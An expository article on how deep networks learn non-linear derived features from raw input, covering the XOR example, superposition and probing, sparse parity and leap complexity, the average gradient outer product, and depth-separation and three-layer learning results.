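# Non-linear features that deep networks derive from raw input

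## What a non-linear derived feature is

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through many steps of arithmetic whose constants come from training on examples. The raw input is the data as the network receives it, such as pixel values, tokens (words or pieces of words), or the moves of a game. Much of what the output depends on is not listed in the raw input. No single pixel shows whether a photograph contains a dog, and a list of moves in a board game doesn't include which squares are occupied afterwards. A trained network often computes such quantities as intermediate steps, and these are called derived features. Many of them are non-linear, meaning that no weighted sum of the numbers in the raw input could equal them.

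### Layers, activations and training

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and produces another, and each number in the new vector comes from one unit. The unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). The simplest such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The vector a layer produces for one input is called that layer's activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

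The weights start out small and random, and training adjusts them. The network runs on examples, a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and gradient descent changes each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the derivatives this requires, working backwards from the output one layer at a time. The loss function evaluates only the output, and the training data don't specify what a hidden layer should compute, so any feature that develops there does so because it helped to reduce the error in the output.

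A feature is a function of the input that the network's activations represent. The second condition, being represented, is hard to define precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an influential study of very small networks, considered three definitions of a feature. The first allows any function of the input, which makes an arbitrary mixture such as "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second requires that humans understand the feature, which excludes anything a network might discover before people do. The third, which the paper leaned towards while admitting that it is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a whole unit. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adds the causal requirement that changing the feature inside the network should change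 the related behaviour.

A linear feature is a weighted sum of the raw input's entries, w1x1 + w2x2 + … , possibly plus a constant. An example is the average brightness of an image. A feature is non-linear if no choice of weights and constant can produce it.

### The XOR network

The standard small example is XOR, or "exclusive or". It takes two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

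XOR is non-linear because no weighted sum w1x1 + w2x2 + b can match it on all four inputs. The weighted sum's values at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, and so do its values at (0,1) and (1,0). XOR's values add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. The weighted sum with the least squared error outputs 0.5 for all four inputs, according to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues.

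The sum still fails if it only has to be positive when XOR is 1 and not positive when XOR is 0, because the same two totals would then have to be positive and not positive at once. Geometrically, no straight line separates the points (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of this kind cannot compute XOR, and Jurafsky and Martin still use the result to explain why networks need more than one layer.

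One hidden layer with two units is enough. The textbook's solution sets

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

and takes h1 − 2h2 as the output.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2h2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit counts how many inputs are on. The second stays at zero until both are on, at which point subtracting it twice cancels the count. The ReLU is indispensable even though it changes only one number in the whole calculation. Without it the two units would take the values (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which lie on a straight line, and the output would have to rise along that line and then fall again. A weighted sum cannot do that. The ReLU moves (0, −1) to (0, 0), the three points no longer line up, and a weighted sum can now fit them. If the hidden layer had no such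 bend anywhere, it would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. (XOR extends to more than two inputs, where its name is parity, and there it becomes a standard hard case for training.)

### Two senses of "non-linear"

XOR is a non-linear function of the input, but it is linearly decodable from the hidden layer, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations, with weights 1 and −2, recovers it exactly. People use "non-linear" to describe both a feature's relation to the input and its relation to the activations, and conflating the two causes much confusion.

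The hidden layer in this example represents two features, XOR and AND, where AND equals 1 when both inputs are 1. The activation vector (h1, h2) always equals XOR × (1, 0) + AND × (2, 1), as can be checked against the table. Each feature has a fixed direction, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. Elhage and colleagues call a representation of this form linear. They say the features are "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input" and that only the step from features to activations is linear.

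A feature can also be linear in the input but stored non-linearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with two independent features, each equal to 1 with some small probability p and otherwise 0, which share a single number h = f1 − f2. If f1 and f2 are two entries of the raw input, they are linear in the input, but the best linear readout of f1 from h accounts for only half of f1's variance, however small p is. ReLU(h) equals f1 except when both features are on, and it accounts for a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. A poor linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

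Large models seem to store some features along single directions and others along curves. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list studies of language models that found sentiment along a single direction, the days of the week around a circle, and numbers along a spiral. They think counterexamples like the circle and the spiral refute the strong claim that every feature a network uses lies along a direction. The weak claim, that some features do, has plenty of support, but they doubt it is specific enough to be called a hypothesis.

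### What a layer adds

A network cannot create information about its input. The pair (x1, x2) already determines its XOR, just as a photograph already determines whether it shows a dog. By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries at most as much information about X as Y does. The XOR network loses some information. If the four inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits, the hidden layer carries 1.5 because (0,1) and (1,0) map to the same point, and the output carries 1.

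Deriving a feature puts the input's information into a more useful form. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout holds at least as much information, but only the photograph is useful to somebody standing in front of the lion. For a network, the useful form is very often a linearly decodable one, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums. Elhage and colleagues point out that a unit in that layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in one step, whereas a feature stored in some other way would need further layers to unpack it.

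Alain and Bengio measured the change of form in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They trained a separate linear classifier on the activations at each of 17 points in the network and recorded how often it named the wrong object. The error was 99% at the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of depth, because the later classifiers had many more inputs. To keep the classifiers small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, which left 3 numbers at the input and 2,048 at the end. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, which a difference in the number of inputs cannot explain.

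Saying that activations represent a feature is informative only if we also limit how the feature may be read out, or give evidence that the rest of the network uses it. If it were enough that some procedure could recover the feature, the raw pixels would already represent everything the network computes from them.

### From hand-built to learned features

For decades, people designed the non-linear features by hand. The perceptrons of the 1960s had "feature analysers" between input and output, but their designers fixed the connections by hand, and only the last step was trained. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) contrasted these perceptrons with their own method, which also trained the hidden units.

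"Learning Representations by Back-propagating Errors" (1986) describes a network trained to detect whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its centre. Symmetry is a non-linear feature, since no single input gives any evidence of it. The network had two hidden units and learned a solution after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Within each hidden unit, inputs at mirror-image positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, which meant that no other pattern could cancel.

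Their better-known task involved two family trees, one English and one Italian. The network received a person and a relationship, with one input unit for each of 24 people and 12 relationships, and had to output the relative. Hidden units came to distinguish nationality, generation and branch of the family, none of which is explicit in the input encoding. The network was also correct on the four facts held out of training, though four is a very small test. The person features in the hidden units show that a derived feature can be informative and still be linear in its input. With one input unit per person, "is Italian" is the sum of the twelve Italian units.

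Building features by hand remained the dominant approach until deep learning took over. *Deep Feedforward Networks* says this took decades of human effort for each separate task, and specialists in speech or vision could pass little on to one another. In language processing, researchers wrote feature templates, which were rules that turned text into quantities thought to matter for a classifier. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* notes that learned features now lead in many applications and can beat engineered ones where data is abundant, but they may have no easily explained interpretation.

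Even tiny networks can be hard to interpret. *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a section of that chapter, implements the rule "if x then y, else z" with two handwritten hidden units, ReLU(x + y − 1) and ReLU(−x + z), each with an obvious meaning. Training the same architecture on the same rule produced ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74) and a second unit that was no simpler. The trained network's outputs were within 1% of the right answers, but it was hard to tell why from its weights.

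### Looking for features in a trained network

Researchers therefore study activations as well as weights. One tool is a probe, a small model that is often only a weighted sum. They train it to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations without changing the network. In the example above, a linear probe for XOR fails on the raw input and succeeds perfectly on the hidden layer. If a probe succeeds, the quantity can be recovered from those activations, though a flexible probe may have learned to compute the quantity itself.

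An intervention is a deliberate change to activations, made to see how the output responds. Setting h2 to zero in the XOR network changes the output for (1,1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three outputs unchanged. Unlike a probe, this shows that the output depends on h2 and for which input.

Both methods would be easier if each unit stood for one feature, but often a unit responds to several. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows a unit in an image classifier that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. When Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to pass five features through two dimensions, it kept only the two most important if the features were usually active. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.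 Because the directions overlap, features that are active together interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) computes this interference for a pentagon whose neighbouring directions are 72° apart: with two neighbours active at once, reading off the first gives 1.31 instead of 1. Such errors are tolerable if few features are active together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Units that respond to several things do not prove it, since rotating a set of perpendicular directions away from the units also produces them. Superposition is nevertheless the working assumption behind sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for finding features without labels.

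Much of this work studies the residual stream of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The residual stream is a vector at each token position that starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. Later layers read from the same vector, so a feature that one layer writes there stays available to them unless something overwrites it.

We know what each hidden unit in the XOR network computes because people designed both units by hand. In a network trained by gradient descent, nobody chooses what the hidden units compute, which raises several questions. Why does training on outputs alone produce one non-linear feature and not another, and how many examples does it take? How can researchers detect such a feature in the activations and tell whether the network uses it? If they have no list of candidates to probe for, how can they find the features,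 name them, and test whether those names are accurate?

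## How training picks out the relevant inputs in a shallow network

Theory is most developed for networks with a single hidden layer, which theorists call two-layer networks because they also count the output layer. Learning a feature in such a network largely means learning which inputs, or which weighted sums of inputs, the hidden units should respond to. This is much easier when parts of the target function allow training to find the relevant inputs a few at a time.

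### Fixed and learned features

A network can fit its training data with hidden units that barely change. If the hidden weights keep their random starting values and only the output layer trains, the hidden units compute a fixed set of non-linear features, and training finds the best weighted sum of them. Kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms, also fit a weighted sum of fixed features. They usually do this through a kernel, a function K(x, z) that measures how similar two inputs are.

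Very wide networks can act as kernel methods even when all their weights are trained. Under one way of scaling the initial weights, each weight changes so little during training that the hidden features stay practically constant. The network's kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, then depends on its architecture and not on the data. Researchers often call this lazy training. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that widening a network under this scaling lets it represent more functions but makes it worse at learning features.

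In one experiment, two networks were trained on photographs of faces, some with glasses. One had its first layer frozen, and the other had all its layers trained. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the fully trained network made significantly fewer errors on new images, and its first-layer weights had come to emphasise the pixels where glasses would be.

A fixed set of features has to be large because it must work for every target the model might need to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, cite proofs of this for functions of d binary inputs. If the longest product of inputs in the function has D factors, a kernel method needs on the order of d^D examples and at least as many features, even if only a handful of the inputs matter. A network that trains its hidden layer needs to build features only for the target it is learning.

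### Targets that depend on a few directions

Much of the theory concerns targets of the form

y = g(Ux)

where x is the vector of d inputs and U is a matrix with r rows, r being much smaller than d. Each row of U defines one weighted sum of the inputs, and g, the link function, can be any function of those r sums. The target is a single-index model if r = 1 and a multi-index model if r is larger. The data determine only the space that the rows of U span, which Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, call the index space. A different mixture of the same rows would do equally well with a different g.

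XOR fits this form, since both hidden units of the XOR network receive the same sum, x1 + x2.

*Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023) therefore describes two-layer networks as learning linear features, meaning the sums Ux. The hidden units' outputs are still non-linear in the input, and "linear" describes only what gradient descent has to find among d dimensions. Once the hidden units respond to the right sums, the output layer can fit g in only r dimensions by combining units that bend at different points.

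The number of examples needed to find U depends on g. For a single-index target y = g(u·x) with independent, normally distributed inputs, the simplest estimate of u is the average of y times x over the examples. In expectation, this equals u multiplied by the average slope of g. For an increasing function such as tanh, the estimate works once the number of examples is well above d. For g(z) = z², it fails because the positive and negative slopes cancel, but a similar estimate based on the average second derivative succeeds. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, both averages are zero. Bruna and Hsu describe these cases by the information exponent, which is the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero coefficient when g is expanded in Hermite polynomials, the standard polynomials for normal data. The exponent is 1 for tanh, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z.

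The same cancellations slow gradient descent. A random starting weight vector has an overlap of only about 1/√d with u, and for a target with information exponent p, the pull towards u is proportional to that overlap raised to the power p − 1. Bruna and Hsu report that online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses each example once, therefore needs about d^(p−1) examples when p is 3 or more. For z³ − 3z, where p = 3, this is about d² examples, whereas an exhaustive search over directions would need a number proportional to d.

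Other algorithms can do better than online SGD. Squaring the labels of the z³ − 3z target gives a function with a degree-2 component, which lowers the exponent from 3 to 2. The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that SGD can get a similar benefit without transforming the labels if it reuses batches and the learning rate is large enough.

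### Sparse parity

Transforming the label doesn't help when the label has only two values, because any transformation then just shifts and rescales it. One example is sparse parity, where each of the d inputs is +1 or −1 at random and the label is the product of k of them. (If −1 stands for "on", the product of two inputs is their XOR.) The learner doesn't know which k inputs are relevant.

A small number of examples is enough to determine the relevant inputs. With 50 inputs and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. A wrong triple agrees with any one label half the time, so the chance that any wrong triple agrees with all of 20 random examples is below 2%. Searching for the right triple is hard because a relevant input has zero correlation with the label, just like an irrelevant one, and so does the product of any wrong set of inputs. A guess with two of the three inputs right therefore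 scores no better than a guess with none right.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that any algorithm that learns from the data only through noisy averages, as gradient descent roughly does, needs on the order of d^k of them. Gaussian elimination solves the problem quickly if every label is correct, but it fails with even slight label noise, and researchers believe that any algorithm needs about d^k steps to solve the noisy problem.

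Gradient descent still gets a signal because a ReLU unit is active on only some of the examples. Suppose there are five inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label is y = x1x2. Take one ReLU unit with all five weights equal to 1, and a loss that falls as the unit's output agrees more with the label. Gradient descent changes weight i in proportion to the average of y·xi over all 32 possible examples, counting those on which the unit is inactive as zero. For the first weight, y·x1 equals x2, because x1 times itself is 1. The unit is active when most inputs are +1, so x2 is more often +1 than −1 on those examples, and the average is 3/16. For the third weight, y·x3 equals x1x2x3, and the average is −1/16. One step therefore raises both relevant weights and lowers the three irrelevant ones by a third as much.

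In general, a relevant weight receives a signal from a product of k − 1 inputs, and an irrelevant weight receives one from a product of k + 1. For this starting point and even k, Barak and colleagues show that the signal to a relevant weight is larger by an amount of order d^(−(k−1)/2), which they call a Fourier gap. Random sampling adds noise that shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the gap takes roughly d^(k−1) examples.

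### Flat loss, moving weights

Barak and colleagues also trained many kinds of network, including two-layer ReLU networks and small transformers, on sparse parity with 10 to 30 inputs, of which 2 to 4 were relevant. For nearly all the architectures, batch sizes and initialisation schemes they tried, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. Some of these networks had only 10 hidden ReLU units, far too few to cover the thousands of possible subsets of inputs with fixed features. In most runs the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped abruptly.

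Training seems to make gradual progress during the plateau rather than search blindly until it succeeds by chance. A blind search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and very little on which random examples followed. Barak and colleagues also found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily during the plateau, in a way that distinguished these runs from training on noise.

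Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network that shows why the loss doesn't reflect this progress. The network splits the inputs into k groups with one relevant input each, takes a weighted sum within each group, and multiplies the k sums. If every group's weight vector has length 1 and puts weight m on its relevant input, the output's correlation with the label is m^k. With k = 3, tripling m from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the correlation only from 0.001 to 0.027, but doubling m from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the correlation to 0.216. They proved that when k is at least 3 and the number of inputs is large, an idealised version of gradient descent spends almost all its time at an error of 49% or more.

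The plateau can occur without a local minimum that traps training. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies the parity of all the inputs in tree tensor networks, a different kind of model, and proves that there are no minimum-norm spurious local minima. The loss can decrease along a path from one half-learned state, but the path is extremely flat at first, and this initial stretch gets flatter as the number of inputs grows.

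Width can make up for a shortage of examples. A network needs only about k hidden units to represent a parity of k known inputs, however many irrelevant inputs there are. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) asked how much more is needed to discover which inputs are relevant. For non-negative initial weights and d inputs in total, they found that the number of fresh examples multiplied by the "effective width" must be about d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. Effective width is the number of independent directions needed to approximate the hidden units' responses, so a thousand near-copies of one unit add almost nothing to it. The result concerns an idealised learner that sees noisy gradients and cannot change its first layer while every gradient it sees is zero. It may help explain why networks are easier to train when they are much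 larger than their final solution requires.

### Staircases and leaps

Parity is hard because no smaller part of the target gives the relevant inputs away. Compare x1x2x3 with

x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

which depends on the same three inputs. Here x1 correlates with the label directly, so training finds it quickly. x2 has no correlation with the label overall, but it does among the examples with x1 = 1, and a hidden unit that already has a large weight on x1 is active mostly on such examples. After x2, the same thing happens with x3. Functions like this, in which each product adds one input to those already found, have the staircase property.

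Abbe and colleagues generalise it with leap complexity. Any function of ±1 inputs can be written uniquely as a weighted sum of products of inputs. When the products with nonzero weights are listed in some order, each one introduces some number of new inputs, possibly none. The leap is the largest of these numbers, for the order that makes the largest as small as possible. The staircase above has leap 1, and x1x2x3 alone has leap 3.

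Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard network trained by online SGD needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps and as many examples, because each step uses a new one. The table compares this with the minimum for kernel methods, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Steps of online SGD (conjectured) | Examples for a kernel method (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 1 | d | d³ |
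| x1 + x1x2x3 | 2 | d | d³ |
| x1x2x3 | 3 | d² | d³ |

A kernel method gains nothing from the extra terms, because the longest product in every row has three factors. But adding terms can make the target much easier for a network that learns features. For example, the product of six inputs has leap 6 and should take d⁵ steps to learn, but adding the product of the first three inputs reduces the leap to 3 and the number of steps to d².

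In one experiment, a network with 100 inputs and 300 hidden units was trained on a target consisting of x1 and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new group of inputs.

The conjecture covers inputs that are independent and either ±1 or normally distributed, and it allows exceptions for special choices of coefficients. Abbe and colleagues proved a narrower result, for a particular class of functions of normally distributed inputs and a modified form of SGD that trains one layer at a time. Their theorem establishes the sequence of plateaus only when the leaps get larger as training proceeds. They also expect that reusing examples would reduce the required number to about d^max(leap/2, 1).

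### The average gradient outer product

In these problems somebody chose the target and knows which inputs matter. For a network trained on real data, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a formula that relates the learned weights to the inputs' influence on the output. Let W be the weight matrix of the first layer. The diagonal entries of WᵀW show how heavily the hidden units weight each input, and the other entries show which inputs they combine. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) over n training examples is

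AGOP = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xi) ∇f(xi)ᵀ

Its diagonal holds the average squared effect of a small change in each input. The Neural Feature Ansatz is the conjecture that, in a trained network,

WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)^s

for some power s > 0. The original version has s = 1, and the same relation should hold for deeper layers, with gradients taken with respect to the layer's own input. (An ansatz is an assumed form for a solution, which still needs a justification.)

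For a multi-index target g(Ux), the chain rule makes every gradient a weighted sum of the rows of U, so the AGOP has at most r non-zero eigenvalues, and the corresponding eigenvectors lie in the index space. For the parity x1x2x3, the AGOP has a 1 on the diagonal for each of the three relevant inputs and zeros everywhere else. Statisticians used the AGOP to estimate U long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

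Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification datasets and found median correlations above 0.85 between the two sides of the formula. For the first layer of networks that classified faces by attributes such as smiling or wearing a necktie, the correlation was at least 0.97. The researchers started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing the two sides, which favoured a high correlation.

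The formula can also reveal unexpected features. One network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but its AGOP was largest around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%.

Any differentiable predictor has an AGOP, so other models can use it to learn features too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' Recursive Feature Machine does this with a kernel method. It fits the data and computes the AGOP of the fitted function. It then uses this matrix to change how the kernel measures distance, so that influential inputs count for more, and fits the data again. On the 121 datasets, it averaged 85.37% accuracy, compared with 83.76% for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.37% for neural networks.

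It can also learn sparse parities. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) gave it 50 inputs, and after five rounds its matrix was concentrated on the relevant ones. They used 500 examples for a product of two inputs, 5,000 for three and 50,000 for four. This kind of feature learning therefore requires features that can change in response to the fitted function, but not backpropagation.

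### Where the ansatz fails

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved their ansatz only in restricted settings, such as a single step of gradient descent on a first layer that starts at zero. Work from 2025 shows that it doesn't hold in general.

Even the power s depends on the network. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that for networks with L layers and no non-linear functions, the relation holds exactly with s = 1/L if the layers start out suitably balanced. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, it also holds in the long run from other starting points.

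They also found a simple non-linear target for which the ansatz fails at every power: ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), with inputs spread evenly over positive and negative values. A network with two hidden units and no biases can represent this target only by giving each unit one input, so the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are zero. Those of the AGOP are not zero, because both inputs are positive a quarter of the time and then affect the output together. Adding a third hidden unit that receives x1 + x2 makes the ansatz hold exactly, even though the unit has an output weight of zero and so contributes nothing to the output.

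Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a case in which training produces weights that violate the ansatz. The target is 0.02·x1x2 + x3x4, and almost every example is the point (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point only x1 and x2 affect the output, so they dominate the AGOP. But x3x4 has a coefficient 50 times as large, and representing it takes larger weights, so x3 and x4 dominate WᵀW. After training, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was below 0.068.

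Boix-Adsera and colleagues suggest a different formula, which they derive from the fact that the gradient of the total loss is zero once training has converged. With weight decay of strength λ, it follows in a few lines that

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ (∇ℓi) xiᵀ

where ∇ℓi is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the input. In the constructed case its similarity to WᵀW was 0.994. It has a drawback of its own, which is that it says little about how features develop. On an image dataset, the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. For practical prediction the choice between the formulas hardly matters: Recursive Feature Machines based on the new one averaged 85.22% on a nearly identical benchmark, against 85.10% with the AGOP.

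### What the theorems assume

Proofs about parity and leaps usually rely on training procedures that nobody uses in practice. Barak and colleagues' theorem for two-layer networks requires initial weights of ±1 and batches of about d^k examples, large enough to reveal the relevant inputs in a single step. In their experiments, training also succeeded with ordinary random initial weights, and even with one example per batch, but they left open how to prove this.

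Another common assumption is that every step uses fresh examples. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, shows how much this can matter for transformers. The task was non-sparse parity, with half of the inputs relevant. With 18 inputs and 10,000 training steps, a transformer reached 75.7% test accuracy when trained on 8,000 examples but only 50.1%, or chance, when trained on 80,000. It had not fitted the larger training set either. Given 100,000 steps, it learned the parity perfectly from the 80,000 examples, so the extra data slowed optimisation but did not make the final solution worse. Networks without attention improved steadily with more data, though they were also much smaller and had different training settings.

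The least realistic assumption may be that the inputs are independent. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and estimates put the intrinsic dimension of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, at about 15. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) studies a model in which the d inputs form a few clusters, and every input in a cluster is a noisy copy of the same hidden bit. The label can be any function of the hidden bits, including their parity. If the copies are not too noisy, the number of examples required grows only with the square of log d, whereas for a parity of independent inputs it grows as a power of d. A hidden unit with random weights adds up many copies of each bit, so it responds noticeably to all the bits before training begins. This proof also assumes that the layers are trained one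 at a time, and it requires a polynomial activation instead of the ReLU.

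## What additional layers make learnable

A deeper network can compute a non-linear feature in one layer and use it in the next, whereas a two-layer network has to work from weighted sums of the raw input. Theorists have known for decades that this makes some functions far more compact to represent. Determining whether gradient descent finds the compact solution is harder, and most of the positive results date from 2022 or later.

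### Functions that need depth

Take the tent function on the numbers from 0 to 1:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

The tent map is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that rises from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and then falls back to 0. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number of peaks. A network with 20 hidden layers of two ReLU units each can apply it 20 times, producing a sawtooth with 2^20 (about a million) straight pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so the same sawtooth takes about a million units instead of 40.

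Theorists call a result of this kind a depth separation. Matus Telgarsky proved one for sawtooth functions in 2016. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) summarises it as showing that a network of constant width can compute the function with about k² layers, but a network with only about k layers needs on the order of 2^k units even to approximate it. Also in 2016, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved a separation between three-layer and two-layer networks, using an oscillating function that depends mainly on the input's distance from the origin.

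For the next ten years, nobody proved an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the shallower network had three or more layers. Safran's theorem gives one for every pair of neighbouring depths. For each k of at least 2, a ReLU network with k + 1 layers and a width of order d⁴ can compute a function of d inputs that any network with k layers and a width of up to 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) approximates with a mean squared error of at least 1/24. With 50 inputs and k = 3, that limit is about 5.6 trillion units, whereas d⁴ is about 6 million.

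In the new theorem, all the inputs lie at an exponentially large distance from the origin. Rescaling them to a normal size makes the function change exponentially fast. When inputs are instead spread evenly over the cube [−1, 1]^d, a two-layer network of polynomial width can approximate any function with a bounded rate of change to any fixed accuracy, according to a result by Daniel Hsu and co-authors that Safran cites. How much depth helps therefore depends heavily on the inputs. For k of 4 or more, removing the exponential scale from the theorem while keeping its other regularity properties would also settle long-standing open problems about Boolean circuits.

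### Why a compact solution may be unlearnable

A depth separation compares the best possible weights at two depths. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls Telgarsky's theorem "an approximation lower bound, not an optimization theorem".

The sawtooth's average over any stretch much wider than a tooth is ½, so a network whose initial output is smooth gets almost no gradient signal about where the teeth are. Nichani and colleagues note that gradient descent often cannot learn the functions used in depth separations. They also cite a proof that a deep network can learn a function by gradient descent only if a shallow network can approximate it to some extent.

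In recent work, researchers therefore look for functions that a deeper network provably learns from a reasonable number of examples and a shallower one does not. Such a function must be too complicated for the shallow network to learn as a whole, but still contain something that the deep network's lower layers can learn.

### Learning a quadratic feature

The simplest well-studied case is a target y = g(xᵀAx), where A is a symmetric d × d matrix. The feature xᵀAx is the sum of A_ij·x_i·x_j over all pairs of inputs, so it is non-linear. For example, xᵀAx can be the squared length of x in one half of its dimensions minus its squared length in the other half. This target depends on all d directions, so it is not a multi-index model with a small index space.

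Nichani and colleagues study a network with two hidden layers:

h(x) = σ(Vx)

f(x) = (1/m) Σ a_j ReLU(w_j·h(x) + b_j)

The sum runs over the m units of the second hidden layer. The weights V are random and never change, so h(x) is a fixed list of random non-linear features. In the first training stage, the weights w_j start at zero and are updated by a single gradient step. In the second stage, the biases b_j get new random values, and gradient descent trains only the output weights a_j, on a separate set of examples.

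The network's output is zero at the start, so the gradient for w_j is proportional to the average of y·h(x) over the training examples. After the step, every active unit in the second hidden layer receives, up to its sign and bias, the same quantity for a new input x′:

φ(x′) ∝ average of y·K(x, x′)

Here K(x, x′) measures the similarity of x and x′. It is the dot product of h(x) and h(x′), divided by the number of random features. φ(x′) is therefore a sum of the training labels, weighted by each example's similarity to x′. This sum smooths the target heavily, and for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, it shrinks the target's degree-k part by a factor of order d^k. The target g(xᵀAx) has no odd-degree parts, because x and −x give the same value, and no constant part, because the theorem assumes that its mean is zero. The quadratic part is therefore the largest one left after this smoothing.

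That quadratic part is almost exactly a multiple of xᵀAx, whatever the shape of g, as long as the average slope of g is not zero. In high dimensions, xᵀAx is a sum of many small contributions, so its distribution is nearly normal. The target correlates with xᵀAx in proportion to the average slope of g and has almost no correlation with any quadratic feature orthogonal to xᵀAx. This is the same argument as for single-index models, where the average of y times x recovers the direction u, but with random non-linear features in place of the raw inputs. Once φ(x) is close to a multiple of xᵀAx, the second stage only has to fit g as a function of one number.

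### How many examples it takes

The original 2023 analysis required about d⁴ examples. In an April 2025 revision, Nichani and colleagues reduced this to about d² if the first activation function σ has no constant or linear term in its expansion in Gegenbauer polynomials (which play the same role for inputs on a sphere as Hermite polynomials do for normal data). Those terms make K larger but carry no information about a target that has neither, so they only add sampling noise. ReLU has both terms, and the guarantee for ReLU as the first activation still requires about d⁴ examples. A matrix A has roughly d²/2 free entries, so no method could do much better than d².

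The table compares these bounds for a polynomial g of degree 3, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Examples | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, σ without constant and linear terms | d² | 10,000 |
| Three-layer network, more general σ | d⁴ | 100 million |
| Kernel method | d⁶ | 1 trillion |

The kernel method's exponent is the degree of the whole target in the raw input, which is twice the degree of g, while the three-layer network's exponent does not depend on the degree of g.

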